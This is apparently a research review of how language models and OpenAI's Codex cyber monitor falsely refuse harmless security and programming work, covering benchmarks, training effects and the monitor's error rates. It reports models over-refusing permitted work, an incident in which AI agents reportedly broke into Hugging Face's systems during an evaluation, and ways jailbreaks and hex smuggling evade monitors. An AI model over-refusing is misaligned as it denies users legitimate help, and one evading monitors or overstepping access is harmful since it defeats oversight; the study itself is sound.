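| Embedding and annotations | 0.842 |
| Embedding only | 0.827 |
| Annotations only | 0.669 |
| Which model answered | 0.623 |
| The eleven words and authorization phrases | 0.572 |
| Type of task | 0.569 |

Campbell and colleagues call 0.572 close to chance and conclude that a prompt's similarity to harmful content drives refusals. They also found that refused prompts cluster together, with refusals making up 32.7% of a refused prompt's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 12.3% of an answered prompt's.

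The low AUC is weak evidence against keywords, however, because few prompts contained any of them. The following calculation is not in the paper, but it uses only the published rates. If x is the share of prompts with at least one of the eleven words, then

30.5x + 11.2(1 − x) = 12.2

which gives x = 1.0 / 19.3, or about 5%. Only one set of whole numbers matches all the published rates:

| | Refused | Answered | Total |
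|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the eleven words | 36 | 82 | 118 |
| None of them | 255 | 2,017 | 2,272 |
| Total | 291 | 2,099 | 2,390 |

For a feature that a prompt either has or lacks, the AUC depends on two shares. With T for the share of refused prompts that have the feature and F for the share of answered prompts that have it:

AUC = 0.5 + (T − F) / 2

Here T is 36 / 291, or 12.4%, and F is 82 / 2,099, or 3.9%, so the AUC is 0.54. Most random pairs are ties because neither prompt contains any of the words. Adding the authorization phrases, which are about as rare, raises the AUC to roughly 0.56, close to the published 0.572. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, warns that AUC can mislead for yes-or-no features like these because they allow only one threshold.

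A feature this rare would have a low AUC however strong its effect. If the models had refused all 118 prompts containing one of the eleven words and treated the others as before, T would be 118 / 373, or 31.6%, F would be zero, and the AUC would still be only 0.66. Even the difference between the models, one of which refused three times as often as another, gives an AUC of just 0.623.

By the same counts, the eleven words cannot be the main cause, because 255 of the 291 refused prompts contained none of them. The models refused 36 of the 118 prompts that contained at least one. At the ordinary rate of 11.2%, they would have refused about 13, so the words can explain about 23 extra refusals, or 8% of the total. Campbell calls vocabulary the strongest signal in the data and blames "surface‑level lexical cues", which is hard to reconcile with these numbers and with the paper's own argument about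 meaning.

The high score for embeddings doesn't settle whether refusals depend on meaning either. An embedding reflects a text's vocabulary, topic and style as well as its meaning, including words such as "malware" and "password" that are missing from the list of eleven. A fairer test would give a classifier all the words in the prompt but not their order. If it scored close to 0.827, the evidence for the role of meaning would be much weaker. Campbell and colleagues don't report such a test. The clustering is ambiguous for the same reason, and students who sent slightly different versions of one question would increase the clustering.

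### Changing one word at a time

Experiments that change one word of a request but keep its meaning are better evidence. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) ran several on eight open-weight models in *Which Words a Model Fears*. They took harmless OR-Bench prompts that a model had refused and replaced one word with a synonym not associated with harm. This lowered refusal rates by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points.

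Adding a single word to a harmless prompt can make a model refuse it. Zhang and colleagues ranked more than 70,000 words by how far each one pushed the model Qwen3.5-4B towards refusing. They added the ten highest-ranked words, one at a time, to 20 harmless prompts that the model almost never refused. The refusal rate was 37 points higher than when they added neutral words. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime ranked highest, and "hack" was also well above average.

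Individual words therefore affect refusals, at least in these models, but not through a list of banned strings. Zhang and colleagues found that words associated with harm all shift a model's internal numbers in much the same direction. Artificially adding this shift makes refusals more common, and removing it makes them less common. In Qwen3.5-4B the effect appears late in processing, after the model has identified the word. A model can thus respond to a word's meaning and still misclassify the request that contains it. This explanation fits the competition data better than one based on keywords or meaning alone.

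*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extends this to harmless wording. It defines a refusal trigger as what remains of a harmful training example without its openly harmful words. In the models' internal representations, harmless questions that the models refused were closer to these triggers than questions they answered. A model that has learned to refuse requests to write malware might therefore also become more likely to refuse harmless requests that contain the same ordinary programming terms.

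None of this work tested hexadecimal strings. Zhang and colleagues did not focus on security work, which has separate test sets with controlled wording, and their largest model has only 27 billion parameters.

### Telling the model about authorization

Some students told the model that they were on a blue team or that their request was for the competition. The models refused 21.8% of prompts with such an authorization phrase and 11.6% of those without one. Campbell and colleagues then used automatic rewriting to remove these phrases, which was meant to leave the technical request unchanged. The refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

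They suggest two explanations. A justification may mark the request as sensitive and so make the model more cautious. Alternatively, the model may have learned to associate such statements with jailbreaks, because people attempting them often pretend to be security researchers. The study doesn't test either explanation.

Among prompts with one of the eleven words, the models refused 50.0% of those that also had an authorization phrase and 28.7% of those that didn't. With the 118 prompts calculated above, that is 5 refusals out of 10 and 31 out of 108. The 50.0% is the most striking figure but also the least reliable, because it comes from only ten prompts. Ten prompts drawn at random from the 118 would include five or more refusals about 15% of the time, so the difference could easily be chance.

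The main comparison involves more prompts, probably between 120 and 150, but it has the same weakness as the keyword comparison. Students may have mentioned their authorization mostly when they knew that a request sounded bad. The list of phrases is also loose enough to include "our system" and "our network", so "Who logged in to our system last night?" counts as a claim of authorization.

Rewriting the prompts should have dealt with the first problem, and it provides the study's best evidence that the phrases themselves matter. In the published example, a student asked Llama for a "sprayer", a program that tries default passwords on every web application on a network, for a competition try-out and "to train our cyber athletes". Llama refused. The rewritten prompt asked for the same program for a "cybersecurity challenge" and "to enhance our skills", and Llama helped. This example is limited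 evidence because the new version still gives a similar reason and also changes several other words.

A second attempt may also succeed by luck, because models don't always give the same answer twice. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to resend the original prompts too, as Zhang and colleagues did in their experiments, but the paper mentions no such control. A fall from 21.8% to 13.7% is only about eleven prompts.

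Evidence from another profession makes the finding more credible. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud et al., 2026) tested four small open-weight models on 1,000 harmless prompts about subjects such as violence and crime, with and without a sentence about the user's job. Three refused significantly more often when the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or legal counsel at a supreme court. The fourth, Qwen 3, hardly ever refused. The prompts were otherwise the same, so a difference in tasks can't explain the result.

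The effect was less consistent on real documents. With the supreme-court sentence, Llama 3.1 refused to extract information from 69.0% of English paragraphs from Swiss criminal judgments, compared with 18.8% without it. Gemma 4, which the sentence had affected on the test prompts, refused almost none of the paragraphs with or without it.

Kucherenko and colleagues also tried a jailbreak, a sentence stating that the model's usual restrictions didn't apply. Two of the models refused more often after the polite statement about a legal job than after the jailbreak. If models refuse because a claimed role resembles a jailbreak, one would expect the jailbreak itself to cause at least as many refusals. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a jailbreak can also work and so reduce refusals.

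Other studies have found mixed results. Zhang and colleagues added single words that suggest authorization, defence or professional work, and none of these groups of words lowered refusals. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) found that agents testing websites tended the other way, often citing the stated authorization as a reason to proceed. Some developers now check the identity of security professionals instead of relying on what they type.

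### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the competition prompts on models from 2026. The closest substitute is *Same Request, Different Boundary*, in which Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) put 150 real questions from the website Security StackExchange to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and three versions of GPT-5.6. Three experts had sorted the questions as benign, ambiguous or high-risk.

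The models answered almost all the benign questions. In a subset of 25, they gave full answers in 199 of 200 cases. Of the 400 responses to the 50 ambiguous questions, 301 (75.3%) were full answers, 76 were partial answers and 9 were refusals by the model. The provider blocked the other 14, all on two versions of GPT-5.6. A study that searched only the models' answers for refusals, as the competition study did, would have missed the provider's blocks, which made up more than half of the 23 refusals and blocks combined.

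The large apparent improvement on the competition's 12.2% is unreliable because the questions are not comparable. Yang and colleagues kept a question only if all three experts agreed that it was self-contained and belonged in its category. People who post on a question site also tend to explain their problem, whereas a student under attack may type one line.

Results for practical work are much less encouraging. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) gave ten recent models software with known flaws and asked for an explanation of a flaw, a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and a working exploit. They counted all explanation requests as safe and all exploit requests as risky, and security experts judged how much of an attack each proof of concept would supply. Five of the seven closed models refused all the risky requests but also refused 28%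 to 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused either kind. Models also differed in how they reacted to information about the user.

Some of these refusals are debatable, because the boundary between safe and risky proofs of concept is a matter of judgement. Saebo and colleagues compared the experts' ratings in pairs and found that both ratings fell on the same side of the boundary 82% of the time. Still, the refusal rates are too high for such disagreements to explain easily, and they suggest that newer models can be cautious with hands-on security work even when they answer written questions freely.

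Saebo and colleagues also describe a case outside the laboratory. In July 2026, internal OpenAI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. When Hugging Face asked leading AI agents to help with its defence, the agents refused some of the critical work, and the company switched to open-weight models that it ran itself.

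## Test sets of harmless programming requests that sound like attacks

The competition prompts came from real defenders, and nobody controlled their wording. To measure false refusals with controlled wording, researchers build test sets of harmless requests that share words with harmful ones, send the requests to a model and count the refusals. Because every request is harmless, every refusal is a false positive. But the researchers choose requests they expect to confuse a model, so the refusal rate on such a set is not the rate that ordinary users experience.

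### From killing processes to scanning ports

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten safe questions, 25 for each of ten ways a safe question can resemble an unsafe one. Some use a word in a harmless sense, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. Others ask for definitions or ask about violence in a video game. The researchers also wrote 200 unsafe questions by changing the safe ones as little as possible, so that "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". They are needed because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe questions alone.

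One Mistral model fully or partly refused only 4 of the 250 safe questions, but it also fully answered 64% of the unsafe ones. With its original system prompt, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Without that prompt, the figures were 14% and 15.6%, and the model still didn't fully answer any of the unsafe questions. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe questions and partly refused 2%.

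Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models react to particular words and miss what the whole sentence means. They suspect that words like "killing" appeared mostly in harmful examples during Llama 2's safety training, but Meta has not published the data that would settle this. Some of the refusals don't fit the explanation well. When asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, Llama 2 recognized the context but still refused, replying that it couldn't give such advice "whether in a video game or in real life".

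A year later, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta applied the method to security in *CyberSecEval 2* (2024). They define the False Refusal Rate as the percentage of benign prompts that a model refuses because it mistakes them for unsafe ones. Their example of an ambiguous but sometimes legitimate request is help with port-scanning a network, which means checking which services its computers offer to other machines. Several models refused fewer than 15% of the harmless prompts, but CodeLlama-70B refused 70%. It also refused attack requests much more often than its predecessors did, but its refusals of harmless prompts suggest that much of this caution was indiscriminate.

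The boundary between the harmless and attack prompts is debatable. One attack prompt asks for a script that scans a network for services with flaws an intruder could exploit remotely. Network administrators run scans like that too, and might well ask for one in the same message as a port scan.

The scoring is also rough. According to *MITRE and FRR Benchmarks*, Meta's instructions for running the test, the software uses keywords to decide whether an answer is a refusal. When Röttger and colleagues tried a similar method on their safe questions, it counted 13.2% of GPT-4's answers as refusals, compared with 8.4% when people read the answers. One miscounted answer, about disposing of a dead hamster, began with "I'm sorry" because GPT-4 was offering condolences. Small differences between models on Meta's test may therefore mean little, though a rate of 70% is too high to be explained by this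 kind of error.

Research on coding models has paid more attention to compliance with malicious requests than to refusal of harmless ones. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviews thirteen collections of malicious coding prompts and places the False Refusal Rate, the share of harmless requests a model refuses, outside its scope. It says this measure influenced later collections, including MOCHA, which comes with ordinary programming exercises for comparison.

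### XSCode and its mixed score

In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) found Meta's 750 harmless prompts wordy and focused on malicious activity, so they built a set of short programming requests called XSCode. They took security keywords from entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of 943 types of software and hardware flaw, and generated about 5,000 candidate prompts around them. A language model filtered out prompts that sounded unnatural or implied a preference about security. Six graduate students then chose 589 of the more than 3,000 remaining prompts in 24 person-hours, or less than half a minute per candidate.

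An invented example in this style is "Write a class that lets me inject a logger". Injection is a family of attacks in the catalogue, but programmers also "inject" a component when they pass it to the code that uses it.

Liu and colleagues tested five existing models and their own, PurpCode-32B, on both sets. The table gives the share of prompts that each model failed:

| Model | CyberSecEval, 750 prompts | XSCode, 589 prompts |
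|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.9% | 15.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0% | 12.4% |
| PurpCode-32B | 7.3% | 6.5% |
| o4-mini | 7.5% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.5% | 12.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4 has the best result on one set and the worst on the other, probably because XSCode counts both refusals and insecure code as failures. XSCode uses CodeGuru, Amazon's automatic code checker, to identify insecure code. The faults it checks for include resource leaks, such as a file that a program opens but may not close. A model can therefore answer an XSCode prompt helpfully and still fail because its code is careless.

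On a separate test of code security, the same checker flagged about 32% of Sonnet 4's answers as insecure, so insecure code could account for all of its failures on XSCode. The combined score therefore shows only that Sonnet 4 refused between 0% and 15.3% of the prompts.

The CyberSecEval column is closer to a refusal rate but may still be too high. Liu and colleagues replaced Meta's keywords with a language model that sorts answers into refusals, irrelevant answers, unsafe answers and appropriate ones, and they counted all but the appropriate ones as over-refusal. They also gave all six models a system prompt with general safety rules, which can make a model refuse more, as Llama 2's results on XSTest show.

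### Rewarding answers as well as caution

PurpCode-32B's score on XSCode comes from training in two stages. The first stage uses worked examples that cite the security rules relevant to a task. In the second, the model answers many tasks and automatic checks score its answers. Liu and colleagues noticed that a model could exploit this scoring by writing no code, since such an answer never contains insecure code. For prompts designed to elicit vulnerable code, they therefore set the reward at 1 for secure code, 0.8 for a refusal without code and 0 for insecure code.

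These numbers still leave a strong incentive to refuse. If p is the probability that the model's code will pass the check, then:

expected reward for writing code = p

expected reward for refusing = 0.8

Refusing earns more reward on average whenever p is below 80%. The researchers tried the method on a smaller model, with 14 billion parameters, that initially wrote secure code only 65% of the time on one test. The rest of the training discourages refusals because it included 46,000 programming problems and 11,000 basic security questions on which a refusal earns no reward.

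The combination worked for the smaller model. Its failure rate fell from 9.9% to 2.1% on the CyberSecEval prompts and from 16.1% to 2.7% on XSCode, while its share of secure code rose from 65% to 77%. SafeCoder, an earlier training method, achieved 74% secure code from the same starting point, but the resulting model failed 74% of the harmless CyberSecEval prompts. Comparing only the security scores would have made the two methods look about equally good.

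The first stage alone didn't reliably help. It slightly reduced failures on the CyberSecEval prompts in the 14-billion-parameter model, but made over-refusal much worse in the 32-billion-parameter version. Teaching a model security rules can apparently make it apply them too widely until further training corrects this.

### Ordinary tasks and rules learned from failure

All the prompts so far were chosen because they might mislead a model. In *SKILLSHIELD*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used 731 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a software-engineering benchmark whose tasks were not chosen for sounding dangerous. They tested six models with each of five existing defences for coding agents, including Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2, which are separate classifiers published by Meta. None of the combinations refused a task on safety grounds.

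Zero refusals in 731 tasks suggests that false refusals are rare when a request has no particular connection with security, but the true rate may not be zero. If it were 0.4%, a run of 731 tasks would still produce no refusals about one time in twenty.

The researchers' own defence adds a written security policy of up to 10,000 characters to the system prompt. They wrote these policies in two ways, both with the help of a language model. In the first, the model extracted concrete warning signs from known attacks, such as a command that deletes a whole directory or the path to a system's password file. In the second, it derived a general principle from each case in which an unprotected agent had carried out a harmful request.

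Policies made of concrete signs caused refusals on at most 0.14% of the harmless tasks on average, and on 0.68% (five tasks) in the worst case. Policies distilled from failures usually caused few refusals too, but one that was aimed at a group of related attacks made Qwen3-Coder-Next refuse 16.3% of the tasks, or about 119. The policy of concrete signs for the same group made it refuse two.

Wu and colleagues explain that harmless tasks seldom contain a specific command pattern but can share the broader signals that a general principle relies on. In one of their examples, a principle treats a claim of administrator authorization as social engineering (manipulating someone into helping). Real administrators make the same claim, as did some students in the cyber-defence competition.

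Deriving the principles from failures probably makes this worse. An agent that carries out a harmful request usually hasn't recognized it as harmful, so most of these failures are attacks that resemble normal work. A rule broad enough to catch them is likely to catch some normal work too. Under every policy, the agent must also refuse a harmful request outright and may not carry out a safer version, so a false alarm means the user gets no help with the task.

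The broader rules provided some extra protection. Averaged over the six models, attacks in the same group succeeded 52.1% of the time with the distilled policy and 58.4% with the concrete one. It is doubtful that this difference justifies refusing 16.3% of harmless tasks. But 32 of the 36 configurations refused no more than 0.68% of the tasks, so the 16.3% is an extreme case and not the usual result of a broad rule.

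The models received a task description and gave one reply, without opening files or running commands, so the test couldn't detect the false positives that occur partway through live coding sessions.

### Training on reasons without the apology

Developers commonly teach a model to refuse by showing it harmful requests together with model refusals. Many of these begin with a stock sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and continue with a reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested what each part contributes. They trained four small models on 256 harmful requests and 1,024 ordinary instructions, and varied only the wording of the refusals. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct as two sets of harmful requests:

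| Refusals used in training | Safe XSTest questions answered | AdvBench requests answered | MaliciousInstruct requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence and reason | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock sentence only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 80% | 4% | 5% |

Leaving out the stock sentence nearly doubled the share of safe questions that the model answered. Safety sometimes declined slightly. In a Mistral model, training on reasons that named the requested act raised the share of harmful requests answered from 1% to 6% on AdvBench and from 0% to 8% on MaliciousInstruct.

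To see which words the models relied on, Kim and Kim measured how removing a token from a question changed the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer. They sorted the results by hand for 153 harmless questions from two test sets. In "Where can I shoot a good photo?", "shoot" is the risky word and "photo" is the meaningful one, because it shows what the person wants. The model trained only on reasons relied on meaningful words in 150 cases. The model trained on both reasons and stock sentences relied on meaningful words in 17 cases, a risky word in 88 and an uninformative word in 48. People have to judge which words are meaningful, but borderline cases can't explain such a large difference.

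The repetition seems to matter as well as the apology. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason, the model answered only 44% of the safe XSTest questions, although the phrase has nothing to do with safety. Replacing the stock refusal with fifteen different wordings raised the share answered from 39% to 55%, well short of 71%. A fixed opening may lead a model to choose how to begin based on one conspicuous word, before the rest of the question has much influence.

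In another experiment, the researchers picked the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot", and for each one trained a model on data where the stock sentence appeared only in answers to requests containing that word. They then tested the models on 50 harmless questions per word. The "shoot" model answered 36 of its 50 questions, compared with 44 for a model trained without the stock sentence. The effect was weaker for "kill", where the number fell from 41 to 38. For "money" it fell from 30 to 18, but most of that drop wasn't specific to the word, because the four models trained on other words answered only 21 of the "money" questions.

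These experiments used general prompts, not security work. They suggest how a learned association between hex and attacks could also make the model itself refuse, if its safety training examples contained hex mainly in harmful requests followed by a stock refusal. Nobody has reported testing this. This explanation would not apply to blocks by a separate classifier, which isn't trained to write refusals.

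Other researchers try to limit false refusals while the model is writing. Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, run a small safety-trained model beside the main one and let it intervene only when the two disagree persistently. Before starting, the main model rates the request from 0 to 10 for severity (S), actionability, evasion and targeting. With P₁ and P₂ as the two highest of the last three ratings, the risk score is:

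r = max(S, S/2 + (P₁ + P₂)/4)

If r is above 5, the safety model gets a weight of 0.9 whenever it intervenes, and otherwise 0.1. Suppose a request to explain some firmware is rated 3 for severity, 8 for actionability, 2 for evasion and 6 for targeting. Then r is 1.5 + 3.5 = 5, so the weight stays at 0.1. If the request also contains a hex dump and the model takes it for an attempt at evasion, raising that rating to 8, r becomes 1.5 + 4 = 5.5 and the weight rises to 0.9. These ratings are invented, but they show how notation could change the treatment of a request without changing its severity.

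### Encoded text on the attackers' side only

None of these sets of harmless prompts deliberately varies the notation. XSTest consists of single English sentences, and neither Bhatt and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues describe any encoded text among their harmless prompts. CyberSecEval 2 includes hexadecimal as a method of attack. One of its fifteen techniques for making a model disobey its instructions, "token smuggling", hides forbidden content in hex, binary, Morse code or a simple letter-shifting cipher. It rarely worked on 2024 models. Wu and colleagues also tested attacks disguised by drawing the dangerous words in ASCII art (pictures made of text characters), but they tested no disguised harmless tasks.

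Because of this imbalance, a model that refused everything written in hexadecimal would score very well on the disguised attacks and lose no points on the harmless sets.

Prompt-injection detectors, which are classifiers that look for text meant to override a model's instructions, have a similar problem with words. A test set called NotInject checks them with harmless text that contains words typical of such attacks. The form of a text can also strongly affect a detector's response. Wu and colleagues found that agents using one detector, Prompt Guard 2, refused 11.1% of plainly worded requests to run harmful commands, but 99.6% when the requests were wrapped in a familiar jailbreak template. They attribute the increase to the template itself.

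ASCII art had a much less consistent effect on the same detector. The refusal rate was 10.3% for requests to run harmful commands, about the same as without any defence, and 57.2% for requests to write malware, compared with 34.0% without a defence. All these requests were harmful, so the figures measure sensitivity to surface features, not false positives. They still show that an unusual notation doesn't automatically set off every classifier.

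Newer security test sets such as *CyberDualEval* vary the task more than the notation. Researchers could adapt pairs of nearly identical requests, like the Windows and Cisco ones that Linder and colleagues compared, to hexadecimal. One pair might be two strings of equal length, one that decodes to a greeting and one to a command that wipes a disk. A system would have to decode both to treat them correctly.

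### Blocks that the scoring can miss

A prompt set can also misrepresent a commercial service, where a separate classifier may block a request before the model answers. Researchers who run open-weight models on their own computers don't encounter the provider's filters. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons between open models and closed systems such as GPT-4 are unequal because the closed systems may include additional guardrails.

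Even when a test does reach the provider's classifier, a keyword search of the answers can miss the classifier's blocks unless the test software checks for them separately. A keyword search would have missed the blocks on the Security StackExchange questions.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026), an evaluation of security agents, counts a refusal when the agent writes a typical refusal phrase without taking any action, or when the provider returns the signal "content_filter". The published refusal rate combines the two, so it doesn't show how many were provider blocks. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the paper counts refusals only in failed runs.

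Running the test can affect the result, because a provider such as OpenAI could suspend an account that sends hundreds of harmless prompts that sound like attacks. Later prompts would then fail regardless of their content. Spreading the prompts over several accounts, or sending them in a different order each time, would help to detect this.

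## OpenAI's two-stage cyber monitor in Codex

The monitor in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, screens for hacking, whereas Anthropic's filter on Claude Sonnet 4.5 screens for weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI has published some of its monitor's error rates. It described the monitor in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, a policy that ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities. A High model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but the model passed all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, so the company could no longer rule it out.

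### A topic classifier and a reasoning model

The monitor covers the user's prompts, the agent's answers and its tool calls, such as commands it runs. A fast topic classifier decides only whether the content concerns cybersecurity. If it does, the content goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released to check texts against a written policy. Using two stages presumably saves time and money, since most coding has little to do with security and a reasoning model is expensive to run on every message.

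The reasoner places the content in OpenAI's taxonomy of cybersecurity help. These are its main categories:

| Category | What it covers | What the model should do | What the monitor should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk dual use | Legitimate or educational security work that could plausibly support an attack | Help fully | Let it through |
| High-risk dual use | Complex exploitation, vulnerability research by agents, large-scale scanning, or offensive tools aimed at hardened systems | Help, but leave out the high-risk details | Flag it |
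| Harmful action | Help with unauthorized or destructive acts on other people's systems, such as working malware or stealing passwords | Refuse or steer towards something safer | Flag it |

For legitimate users, the boundary between low-risk and high-risk dual use matters most, and OpenAI concedes that experts may disagree about cases near it.

When the monitor flags a request, OpenAI may route it to a less capable model, count a strike against the account, or pass the case to a human reviewer. Users who often need help with high-risk tasks have to verify their identity to keep full access.

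### A binary file in the monitor

Suppose a user asks Codex to write a program that reads the files saved by an old weather station. The format is undocumented, so Codex prints the start of a sample file as a hex dump. It reads the bytes 00 00 02 D0 as the number 720 and guesses that the file holds 720 readings, one for each hour of a 30-day month. It then writes and tests the program. The user never typed any hex, but some may still reach a monitor that covers the agent's actions.

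The topic classifier has to decide whether the session is about cybersecurity. The weather readings suggest it isn't, but working out an undocumented format from raw bytes is a form of reverse engineering, which OpenAI includes in its hacking tests. If the classifier flags the session, the reasoner should classify the work as harmless, or at most as low-risk dual use, and let it through with little delay for the user.

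Now suppose the file is a web server's program and the user wants Codex to find flaws in it and combine them into an attack. The session could begin the same way, with a hex dump and some guesses about its structure, but would end as high-risk dual use or worse. In a roughly similar OpenAI test, GPT-5.3-Codex had to break into a server on a simulated network. It detected that the server was running a modified program, found a copy, reverse engineered it and took control of the server. Earlier models had managed this only when the testers gave them the necessary memory addresses. If a monitor had checked only the middle of the GPT-5.3-Codex session, it would have found an agent studying a binary file.

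The monitor flags a harmless request when the topic classifier passes it on and the reasoner then misjudges it. The classifier may be right to pass it on, since a harmless request can be about cybersecurity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier passes on 4% of all harmless requests and the reasoner wrongly flags 5% of those. The overall false-positive rate is 0.04 × 0.05, or 0.2%. If the classifier passes on 80% of harmless requests that involve firmware or other binary files, and the reasoner still wrongly flags 5%, the rate for those requests is 0.80 × 0.05, or 4%, twenty times as high. Hex could contribute to this difference by making a session look more like security work to the classifier, even if it had no effect on the reasoner. OpenAI's system card for the model has no separate figures for hex or binary files.

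### Error rates on hard examples

OpenAI tested the topic classifier on a sample that resembled real traffic and set the threshold to catch at least 90% of the content about cybersecurity. This recall figure covers all cybersecurity content, much of which is harmless. OpenAI doesn't report the classifier's precision, so outsiders can't tell how much unrelated work reaches the reasoner.

OpenAI tested the reasoner on deliberately difficult examples, including jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version of the monitor and cases on the boundary between low-risk and high-risk dual use. Cybersecurity experts labelled each example by hand, and the reasoner had to separate the high-risk and harmful examples from the rest.

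| | Recall | Precision | Of 100 flagged items | Of 100 items it should flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% | 37 right, 63 wrong | 78 caught, 22 missed |
| Answers | 88.8% | 24.1% | 24 right, 76 wrong | 89 caught, 11 missed |

It would be a mistake to conclude that 63 of every 100 prompts flagged in Codex are harmless. Precision depends on how many of the items deserve a flag, and OpenAI doesn't give that share for its test. Solving the earlier precision formula for the false-positive rate F gives the following, with b for that share, R for recall and P for precision:

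F = R × b × (1 − P) / (P × (1 − b))

If 10% of the prompts deserved a flag, the reasoner wrongly flagged about 15% of the rest. If 20% deserved one, it wrongly flagged about 33% of the rest. For answers, under the same two assumptions, the rates are 31% and 70%. These rates are high, but OpenAI chose the examples because they were hard.

The monitor's precision in everyday use could be higher or lower than its 37% in the test. Most harmless everyday requests are much easier to recognize than the test examples, so the false-positive rate should be far lower. But dangerous requests are also much rarer, which reduces the share of flags that are correct. Telling whether precision is higher or lower would require figures for both the false-positive rate and the frequency of dangerous requests.

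### Why OpenAI accepts false positives

OpenAI says it tried to catch as many dangerous interactions as possible, even if this meant lower precision, and admits that the monitor will sometimes block low-risk use. This tradeoff is reasonable if a missed attack does much more damage than a false alarm, particularly when the false alarm leads to a weaker answer instead of a ban.

False positives also reduce safety. OpenAI lists the monitor's limited precision among the remaining risks of the release, because false alarms fill the review queue and can delay the discovery of real attackers. The monitor's recall is not especially high either. In one exercise, outside testers spent 2,151 hours looking for dangerous content that the reasoner failed to flag, and found 132 confirmed cases. The UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak that worked across many forbidden requests in about ten hours.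 Skilled attackers can put this kind of effort into evading the monitor, whereas developers with harmless requests usually don't know it is there.

OpenAI later responded to this problem in its GPT-5.6 documentation, arguing that a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, so an attacker would struggle to defeat the safeguards repeatedly. Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely for legitimate users in long coding sessions. If a monitor wrongly flagged one message in 1,000, independently each time, a session of 200 messages would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm.

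### Silent rerouting in February 2026

When the monitor flagged a request as high-risk, Codex could send it to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI considered less capable of hacking. At first, users might not find out. In *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the forum Hacker News, a subscriber says Codex suddenly became much slower and felt very different on 12 February. The subscriber turned on logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. A later comment reports the same problem, even after the subscriber had verified their identity. The log entry is good evidence that Codex switched models, but the post doesn't describe the subscriber's work, so it can't show what triggered the switch.

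A participant in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes what appears to be a statement from the company that all versions of Codex will notify users when rerouting happens. The participant also complains that false triggers were locking people out.

Some of the rerouting in February was apparently due to a fault at OpenAI that wrongly flagged users for cyber abuse. OpenAI seems to have fixed it quickly, and most affected users didn't need to do anything to get GPT-5.3-Codex back. Users' accounts of the fault don't include its cause or how many people it affected. Users can't tell such a fault from an ordinary classifier error, so the February complaints are weak evidence of how often the monitor itself was wrong.

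Rerouting is also easy to overlook because the user still gets an answer. Someone who receives poor code from GPT-5.2 may blame GPT-5.3-Codex, and a study that counted only refusals would record the rerouted request as a success. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a personal blog about Codex, recommends checking the model name in the logs.

### What users blame

Vaughan also collected complaints from Codex's public code repository. In April 2026, one user reported being flagged while tidying user-interface code, with no security-related prompts. Another reported being flagged while preparing a machine-learning model for a competition, and a third while reworking a video-download program that used their own browser cookies. OpenAI's representatives replied to the first report, "Thanks for reporting. This will help us tune our classifier."

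Vaughan lists parsing binary formats as a common trigger, reasoning that it resembles reverse engineering. This would be directly relevant to hex dumps, but Vaughan cites no report of it and seems to have inferred it. In a later post, *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*, Vaughan (2026) claims that words such as "secrets", "token", "sync", "fuzz" and "scan" trigger the classifier whatever the user intends.

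Such words may well raise the topic score, but the design OpenAI describes isn't a simple keyword filter, because a reasoning model checks what the topic classifier sends it. "Token" and "sync" are so common in programming that Codex would be nearly unusable if either word were enough by itself.

Users may also misjudge what caused a warning, because the request on screen when it appears may have had no part in causing it. OpenAI says that after an account makes many potentially risky requests, the system may temporarily run extra checks on all of that account's requests to the larger GPT-5.6 models, including those unrelated to security. New risky activity can extend this period. Vaughan similarly reports that flags carry over into users' unrelated sessions.

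As a remedy, Vaughan suggests putting the defensive purpose first, for example by asking Codex to review code for weaknesses "so we can fix them before release", but reports no test of this advice. OpenAI also recommends focusing on a defensive outcome and leaving out unnecessary details of an exploit, but warns that rewording a request doesn't change whether OpenAI allows it. In the student competition, models refused more often when prompts mentioned authorization, although those refusals came from the models themselves and not from a monitor like this one.

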